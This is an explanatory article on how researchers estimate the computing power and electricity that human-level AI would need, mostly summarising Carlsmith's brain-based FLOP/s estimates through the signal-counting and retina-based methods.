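# How much computing power and energy human-level artificial intelligence needs, and how the estimates are made

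## What the estimates measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of thinking tasks, rather than at a single task such as chess or translation. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power and electricity such a system would need. Most start from the human brain, which is the only working example of general intelligence and runs on about 20 watts. Some want to predict when machines will match people, while others want to know whether the electricity supply could support AGI or whether a robot could carry its own computer.

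Published estimates range from about 10¹² arithmetic operations per second to well over 10²¹, a spread of more than nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Much of that spread comes from ignorance about how the brain works. But in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) also found that authors were addressing different questions and that few stated which one.

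### Human level, with and without a body

Definitions of AGI agree that it must be broad, but differ on whether it includes physical abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. They deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. In Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical abilities make a system more general, but a system can count as general without them. A later DeepMind taxonomy, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, goes further and includes control of a body or robotic actuators among the cognitive abilities.

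Definitions that refer to jobs tend to require physical abilities without mentioning them. One definition compared in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and many professions involve lifting, cutting or driving. Roboticists state the physical requirement explicitly. *Physical AI* (2026) defines "physical AGI" as general intelligence together with reliable action in the physical world, at the level of capable humans. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) grades robots on five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars.

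The compute estimates mostly need the narrower sense, so from here on "human-level AGI" means a system that can do the thinking tasks a capable adult can do, at about the speed an adult does them. Where a task also needs a body, Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of the work and leaves out the motors. The estimates concern a system's inputs and outputs, so a machine could meet the standard whether or not it was conscious.

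The definition of "human-level" has to include speed because computing power is a rate. A machine with a tenth of the power can often run the same program in ten times the time, so a definition with no time limit would set almost no minimum for computing power. Carlsmith's sample tasks all have deadlines: an hour to solve a complex software problem, six hours for a set of Putnam competition problems in mathematics, and a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. Definitions of AGI differ more on whether to include speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten components of intelligence, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks, but recommend measuring it alongside them.

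### Operations, precision and memory

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes "assignment", the storing of a value.

FLOP, or floating-point operations, measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either. A teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵, and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸.

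Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but the circuits smaller, so the same chip can process more numbers per second. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU (a type of chip first built for graphics, now the main processors in AI data centres) at 33 teraFLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often use. The rating rises to 4 petaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 17.5 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit and 35 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit, about a thousand times the 64-bit rating. A claim that a chip "equals the brain" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision used.

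A program's speed also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from its memory. The Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes per second, so at its 16-bit rating it can perform about 200 operations for every byte it reads, or about 400 for every 16-bit number. A program that uses each number it reads for only one multiplication and one addition will keep the arithmetic units busy about half a percent of the time. A language model writing one reply for one user is in roughly this position. The fraction of peak FLOP/s that a real program achieves is called utilization.

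Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate and estimates only how much arithmetic is needed. This is a reasonable way to isolate one quantity, but a FLOP/s figure alone is not enough to determine which actual computer would be adequate. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into this problem when simulating a brain. Storing the strengths of all the simulated connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

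### From operations to watts

Energy comes in joules, and power is the rate of using it: one watt is one joule per second. The energy efficiency of a computer is the number of operations it performs per joule, which is the same thing as FLOP/s per watt. One division then links computing to electricity:

**power in watts = required FLOP/s ÷ operations per joule**

If a human-level system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its hardware performs 10¹² operations per joule, it draws 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Running it on the brain's 20 watts would require hardware 50 times as efficient, at 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

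The efficiency in that example is a round number, but it is realistic. NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Dividing the data centre's rated speed by its power gives the efficiency below.

| Precision | Rated speed of the site | Operations per joule | Power for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10¹² | 625 W |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 7 × 10¹² | 143 W |
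| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 71 W |

These are peak ratings. If a program reaches 40 percent utilization while the chips draw full power, the 1,000 watts in the example become 2,500. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the computing requirement, and the power needed grows in proportion to that requirement. At 10¹² operations per joule, Carlsmith's favoured range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires between 10 watts and 100 kilowatts.

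The formula as it stands applies to running compute, the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to produce the system. Dividing this total by operations per joule gives an amount of energy, and the power then depends on how quickly the developers want to finish training. Training can take far more compute than a single use of the system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. At the efficiency assumed above, classifying a picture takes a hundredth of a joule, while training takes 10 million joules (about 2.8 kilowatt-hours), a billion times as much. A statement about how much energy AI "uses" could refer to either.

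### The brain in numbers

The human brain contains about 10¹¹ neurons, which specialize in sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down a long fibre called the axon to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or a thousand to ten thousand per neuron. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often describe the size of this effect with one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most attempts to count the brain's operations begin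 by counting these. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the V100, the NVIDIA chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, draws 300 watts.

FLOP/s alone can mislead because a machine may also need a lot of memory. With the same synapse counts, storing each weight in one byte would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so the weights would fill about 350 to 3,500 GPUs, while 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision would use a quarter of one GPU's computing capacity. One byte per synapse is a naive assumption, and many running copies of a system could share one store of weights. Still, on these numbers, memory determines how many chips to buy, and the power formula gives a lower bound on the electricity.

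### Enough, necessary, equivalent

Carlsmith compares estimating computing power from the brain to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs. A town wants to build a brick bridge, but the only bridge anyone has seen is an old steel one. An engineer can work out how many bricks it takes to do what a given amount of steel does, add them up, and conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough. The engineer can't infer much about the fewest bricks that would work, because studying one bridge doesn't provide a theory of the best possible bridge.

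Counting the brain's operations doesn't by itself establish the minimum computing power that AGI needs. Even if the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second, it doesn't follow that AGI needs at least that many, though people often make this inference. A sufficient figure, together with the software, is enough to show that a machine could run on a given power supply, but showing that it could not requires a necessary figure, meaning a minimum that holds for every possible design.

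The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to perform at least some tasks in a nearly optimal way while using most of its resources. If so, the resources the brain uses for those tasks would be close to the minimum they require. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

"Equivalent" is worse, since it is not clear what the word asks for. How many bricks is a steel bridge equivalent to? Carlsmith finds four things people might mean when they ask this about the brain:

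- the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method whatever;
- the FLOP/s needed to do them in a brain-like way;
- the FLOP/s needed by a system that people, or some search process such as evolution, could actually find;
- some looser comparison with computers, such as the number of "operations" the brain performs each second.

The brain-like version sounds the most natural, but it leaves open how brain-like the machine has to be. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, running the video game Donkey Kong. A new machine that plays the game "the way the 6502 does it" might have to copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the general layout of the chip, and each choice gives a different number of operations. Copying at the lowest level also greatly inflates that number. Simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take far more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s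 that the V100 itself performs. The same objection applies to estimates that count every protein or ion channel in the brain. Many more ion channels open and close each second than spikes pass through synapses, so an author needs to justify counting one rather than the other.

For predicting dates, Carlsmith prefers the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will actually use. This is also the hardest of the quantities to estimate from neuroscience, because it depends on what engineers invent.

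### Hardware without software

The best-known early forecasts, by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, plotted the growth of computer power and marked the year in which it would reach the brain's. An obvious objection is that a computer with enough FLOP/s still needs software. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and had further arguments. Moravec thought that computer power determined how fast AI advanced, and that the programs would follow once the machines were powerful enough.

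The brain can be used to estimate how much computing power is needed, but even a complete wiring diagram has not been enough to supply the program. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reported that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. With only 302 neurons to simulate, computing power was hardly the obstacle. The map leaves out how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds, which are difficult to measure in a living animal.

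Better measurements would help, though perhaps less than hoped. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's standard methods on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and alter anything. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not produce a meaningful description of how the chip processes information, even though its designers understood this completely.

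Machine learning can produce software that nobody would have known how to write. Developers set up a network with adjustable numbers, and a training process tunes those numbers on data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way from about five million games against itself. Part of the difficulty of creating the software thus becomes a question of how much computation training takes, which researchers can try to estimate. That amount depends on the compute needed to run the system, because training consists largely of running it over and over. Researchers cannot determine from the brain's FLOP/s alone how much ability a given amount of training will produce.

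## Counting the brain's signals

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its signals and assign each one a cost in arithmetic. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and gives it more weight than any other. It rests on the idea that a process inside a brain cell matters to what a person can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that received the same signals as the cell and sent out the same ones in response would do the cell's job, even if it left out nearly all of the cell's chemistry. The total is then a sum:

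**total FLOP/s = ordinary signalling between neurons + learning + other kinds of signalling**

Ordinary signalling covers both the effect of each spike at a synapse and each neuron's "decision" about whether to fire. Carlsmith prices these separately.

### Spikes through synapses

The number of spikes through synapses per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate, which is hard to determine. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even those rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

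Energy gives a better handle on the average. Every spike costs fuel, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie worked out how many the brain can afford. The answer for the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) was 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if every uncertain number is set so as to make spikes look cheap. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. AI Impacts, a research group that collects estimates of this kind, settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second after combining several sources. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1:

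- low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second
- high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

In the simplest model, each of these events takes one FLOP. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, so the program adds that weight to a running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition can also be done at low precision. Most estimates put the precision of a synapse's strength at five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

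Real synapses are more complicated than this. The probability that a spike releases chemicals ranges from under 10 percent at some synapses to over 90 percent at others. The effect on the receiving neuron also rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the timing can matter when several spikes arrive close together. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 40 FLOP per spike for the rise and fade alone. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves some room for things nobody has thought of. The estimate for synapses therefore ranges from 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

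### The same sum with other numbers

People have been doing this multiplication for decades. The table compares Carlsmith's version with some earlier ones by Sarpeshkar, the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ray Kurzweil, all taken from Carlsmith's survey of the literature.

| Author | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Cost of each signal | Total per second |
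|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas (1996) | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to an operation | about 10¹² |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | about 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | about 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil (2005), upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 calculations | about 10¹⁹ |
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 50 FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10¹⁵ |
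| Carlsmith (2020) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

These estimates are all based on counting spikes at synapses, so they are not independent evidence for one another. If that is the wrong way to measure a brain, all of them are wrong.

Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is probably the most widely repeated of these figures, and it depends on an implausible firing rate. Kurzweil assumed that every connection is used again as soon as it resets, which takes five milliseconds. That gives 200 signals a second per connection, more than a hundred times what Lennie's energy budget allows. At 0.1 to 1 signals per second, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections give a total of only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The 10¹⁹ figure also assumes 200 signals a second, but allows 1,000 calculations per signal to cover complicated interactions between signals in a neuron's dendrites. Kurzweil meant it as an upper bound for simulating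 a particular person's personality, which is a more demanding goal than matching human abilities.

AI Impacts also converted signals into FLOP/s another way, using a standard supercomputer test that measures how many links a machine follows per second as it searches a large random network. If a spike through a synapse counts as following one link, the brain scores between about 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴. The eight supercomputers that AI Impacts examined had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second, so a brain with the same ratio would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is little reason to expect the brain to have this ratio, because engineers choose the balance between arithmetic and communication to suit the programs they want to run, and that balance has shifted over time.

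### Decisions to fire

Simulating neurons can take roughly as much computation as simulating synapses, even though the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses. The program has to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second. But it may have to check whether each neuron should fire at every time step, and many simulations use 1,000 or more steps per second.

The cost then depends on the model of the neuron. Carlsmith works through three well-known ones:

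| Model of a neuron | FLOP per time step | Length of time step | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, as in most AI systems | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

A simple artificial neuron adds up its inputs, and if the total is negative, it outputs zero. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, uses a set of equations to track the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane. Izhikevich's model has only two equations, but he argues that it can reproduce all the main firing patterns seen in the cortex.

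Carlsmith considers the Izhikevich model a sensible default and thinks running Hodgkin–Huxley for every neuron would be overkill, partly because fairly simple models predict spikes quite well. In one review, such models captured 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons (the main excitatory cells of the cortex) and up to 100 percent for some other cells. But those tests injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, which leaves out whatever the dendrites do. Nobody knows how accurate a prediction has to be, either. For comparison, a model of human speech could get the volume, rhythm and turn-taking right without ever producing a meaningful sentence.

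The same ambiguity exists in one of the best-understood circuits, a group of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives. These neurons generate a rhythm that drives the stomach's muscles, and single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley models, which ignore the cell's shape, reproduce the rhythm well. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that the real circuit also moves smoothly between different modes of operation, which most models fail to do.

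The per-neuron figures could also be too high, even for a given model. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then calculate all at once when the neuron would have fired. Sarpeshkar's estimate counts the 1,200 FLOP needed for a millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model only when a neuron spikes. At up to one spike per second per neuron, 10¹¹ neurons would need up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure in the table.

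### Learning and the other signals

A model with fixed weights could not learn, so the estimate has to include the computation needed to model how experience changes the brain. Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts this among the largest uncertainties in the method. Most known learning rules need little computation, though. The Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation, the method that trains most artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, which gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories don't erase old ones, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

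Many of the changes are also slow. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory synapses sit. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse should cover learning as well, which leaves the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagreed. He argued that the brain may also be tuning its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane), which would require more computation because the brain has far more ion channels than synapses.

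The brain also has ways of signalling that have nothing to do with ordinary spikes at synapses. Some of them plainly matter to behaviour. What matters for the estimate is whether simulating them would cost much *on top of* everything already counted, and Carlsmith's best guess is no:

- Neuropeptides, which spread through the fluid between cells, act slowly and on whole groups of neurons. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet.
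- Glia, the brain's other cells, would at most double the total if each one cost as much to simulate as a neuron. On one estimate they use about 3 percent as much energy per cell, which suggests that they do less.
- The electric fields that neurons create shift their neighbours' voltage by under 0.5 millivolts, when a resting neuron needs about 15 to fire.

Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly from one cell to another, are harder to dismiss. They work in a fraction of a millisecond, and a simulation might have to update them at every time step. If there are 1,000 time steps a second and ordinary synapses receive about one spike a second, electrical synapses would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary ones to avoid dominating the count. Neuroscientists think they are much rarer, but Carlsmith has no figure and relies mostly on the field treating them as minor.

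### What Carlsmith concludes

The estimates for the three parts all range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but they match because of how Carlsmith made them. Carlsmith started with one FLOP per spike, allowed a hundredfold margin, and then checked that various models of neurons and learning fit within it. Adding the three parts would give 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks the estimates are too rough to justify that precision.

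Carlsmith also considers methods that start from particular functions, such as vision, or from the brain's energy supply. Taking all the methods together, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain on any cognitive task, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent. Carlsmith is a philosopher, and these are his personal probabilities after consulting more than 30 experts. The experts were not a representative sample, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk leaned towards lower numbers.

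At the 10¹² operations per joule assumed earlier, 10¹⁵ operations per second needs a kilowatt, while 10²¹ needs a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The power estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the high figures have any support.

### How much detail to copy

The high figures mostly come from people who want to copy a brain, rather than build something that does the same tasks. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of reproducing a particular brain in software. They estimated the computing power for each level of detail:

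| Level of detail | FLOP/s to run in real time |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology (currents within each neuron) | 10²² |
| Metabolome (the cell's chemical concentrations as well) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most people seemed to expect that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power. The respondents were not a random sample, since they were all attending a workshop on brain emulation.

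Why does the roadmap get 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons when Carlsmith gets around 10¹⁵? They don't disagree much about the biology. The roadmap multiplies the number of components by the operations per component and by the number of time steps per second, so it pays for every synapse at every tick, whether or not a spike has arrived. With ticks of one millisecond and a synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, all but one in every 1,000 to 10,000 of those updates fall on a silent synapse. (Carlsmith points out that the roadmap's own inputs, 10¹⁵ components × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps, multiply to 10¹⁹, so the 10¹⁸ may be a slip.)

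The roadmap's successor, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causes, from simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it. AGI needs only the outputs, so its developers can ignore any biological detail that doesn't affect performance, while an emulation may have to include it. The roadmap's estimates are therefore a poor guide to what AGI requires, even if they are correct for emulation.

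After 17 years, researchers still haven't settled which level is right. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central question and propose to answer it by experiment, starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, because researchers can collect nearly complete data on them. They also report that a single GPU can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and that large GPU clusters have run networks of highly simplified neurons approaching the scale of the human brain. Memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips have replaced raw arithmetic as the limits on simulations at the scale of mammals.

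### One neuron as a deep network

The most concrete evidence for a very high figure comes from a study of a single cell. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London used a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large cell in the cortex. They fed the model random patterns of spikes through 1,278 input channels and recorded how its voltage changed and when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the input alone.

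Small networks failed, and the larger network that worked had seven layers of 128 units. It predicted spikes with a score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, and explained about 95 percent of the variation in voltage.

Carlsmith calculated that, for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, the network's first layer performs 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps and the other six layers perform 3.4 million, or about 10 million in all. That is 10¹⁰ steps a second, and each step counts as two FLOP. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, excluding learning. The detailed model that the network imitates needs even more computation, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP/s for a whole brain, though Carlsmith marks that figure with a question mark.

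Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at many synapses whose effect depends on the local voltage, so that inputs arriving close together can amplify each other. When the researchers removed them from the simulated cell and left only the simpler AMPA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), which describes the same experiments, calls this result surprising because the cell still had its full branching shape and many other voltage-dependent currents.

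A neuron can't necessarily do everything that the seven-layer network predicting it can do, so this result doesn't show that the brain has the power of 10¹¹ such networks. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing what a real neuron of this type can do by teaching it a task that such a network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith that this was very unlikely to work. In a more modest experiment, Toviah Moldwin and a colleague gave a simulated layer 5 cell the learning rule of the perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. According to *Functional Connectome* (2022), the cell did about as well as an ordinary perceptron.

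The original authors had also warned that a much smaller network might do the same job, and this turned out to be right. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, took the same data and the same standard of accuracy and designed a model that works more like a neuron. A conventional network of this type has no memory, so it has to look back over a long window of past inputs at every step. Theirs keeps a small set of internal variables that fade at different speeds, and updates them as new spikes come in. The sizes needed to reach the standard were:

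| Model | Adjustable numbers (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped into branches | 8,104 |
| Smallest version of the branched model | 5,329 |

The last big saving came from adding up neighbouring inputs along each dendritic branch before any more complicated processing. This fits an argument that Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had made to Carlsmith. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of complicated (nonlinear) operations they perform can't exceed the number of inputs. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear operation takes 10, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOP per step without dendrites and 1,120 with ten branches that each do some processing of their own. Even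 if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

The smaller model lowers the estimate for the whole brain. If each of its 8,104 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, simulating one neuron takes about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, and simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is more than a thousand times lower than the original estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The conversion is rough, but its error can't be large enough to explain the difference.

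The figure of 1.6 × 10¹⁸ is itself probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of those are tiny granule cells with few synapses each. Counting only the other 20 percent brings the total to about 3 × 10¹⁷, just above the top of Carlsmith's range.

This doesn't prove that the brain is simple. Spieler and colleagues needed around 20 memory variables and strongly nonlinear processing to match the cell, so a neuron that only adds up its inputs would imitate it poorly. They were also copying a simulation, which might leave out things that real neurons do, and the simulated cell never learned. But the best specific argument for 10²¹ FLOP/s is now much weaker, and the main remaining reason to consider such numbers is that nobody can rule them out.

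### Could much less be enough?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith is also sympathetic to low estimates, and finds the reasons to go below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s stronger than the reasons to go above it.

Counting low-level parts can overstate a system's computing power. The V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second, so simulating it at one FLOP per transistor per tick would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual performance. Neurons aren't transistors, and the error for the brain could be much smaller, or the count could be too low if synapses do more than the models assume. But if spikes are the brain's equivalent of transistor switching, counting them will overstate the brain's performance.

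There is some direct evidence that the brain's signals are at least partly redundant. When researchers record from a local network of thousands of neurons, they find that the activity follows only about ten independent patterns. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably, much as a pollster questions many people to get one percentage. A digital computer has no such noise and could store the quantity once. Carlsmith doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but lists it as the first thing to investigate with more time.

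Christiano also compared how fast the brain and a V100 move data. By a rough estimate, the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes a second between neighbouring neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 reads its memory at 10¹² bytes a second and exchanges 3 × 10¹¹ with other chips. If evolution was about as good at designing for computation as for communication, the brain's computing power should be no greater than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked these figures and gave them little weight.

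The comparison looks very different when it includes memory, because a V100 holds only 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes. The brain may need less than one byte of storage per synapse, though. Published estimates range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits per synapse, or from 3 terabytes to around 600 for the whole brain. Even 3 terabytes would fill 100 V100s or 11 Rubin GPUs. Anyone who claims that a human-level system could run on a single chip therefore has to argue that it needs far less stored knowledge than the synapse count suggests, as well as less arithmetic. That could well be true, since redundant neurons would mean redundant synapses.

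Jacob Cannell, another AI researcher, objected to Byrnes that GPUs handle sparse signals badly. GPUs work best when they perform the same operation on large, regular blocks of numbers, including zeros. Carlsmith's low figures also assume that a silent synapse needs no computation. A machine that processed every synapse every millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per synapse each time, eliminating the saving from skipping silent synapses.

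Memory bandwidth makes this worse. A Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so a cluster of them with every synapse in memory could visit each synapse about 67 times a second. Updating every synapse each millisecond would require 1,000 visits a second, and adding FLOP/s would not speed up the memory reads.

Carlsmith regards the silent synapses as an engineering problem. Software can skip them, as an IBM team's large brain simulation did in 2009 by updating neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Chip designers are also trying to build hardware that skips zeros. Another option is to have each unit pass on a number representing a firing rate instead of individual spikes, as ordinary artificial networks do, which allows much longer time steps. Without some such method, a chip rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s will process far fewer than 10¹⁴ useful synaptic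 events per second.

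## Scaling up from functions that machines reproduce

A different family of estimates sets aside the brain's signals and looks at the jobs it does. Computers can already do some of these jobs, such as finding the edges in an image or transcribing speech. Researchers can measure what such a program costs to run, guess what share of the brain does the same job, and divide:

**whole-brain FLOP/s = FLOP/s of the program ÷ share of the brain that does the job**

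If a program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and a thousandth of the brain does the same work, scaling up gives an estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It doesn't need a synapse count or a firing rate, so it could in principle reveal a mistake that all the signal-counting estimates share. He still gives it less weight than counting signals, because it is hard to tell what a piece of brain is doing, whether the program does the same thing, and whether the rest of the brain resembles that piece.

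### The retina

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. It has about 100 million neurons. Its final stage is about a million ganglion cells, each of which sends one fibre down the optic nerve and carries signals about one patch of the image.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treated each ganglion cell as a detector of edges or movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

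10⁶ ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 images per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

By Moravec's reckoning the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The factor of 100,000 is doubtful. Moravec took the retina to be less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose synapse estimate appeared earlier, gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. With Sarpeshkar's figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the total drops to 4 × 10¹².

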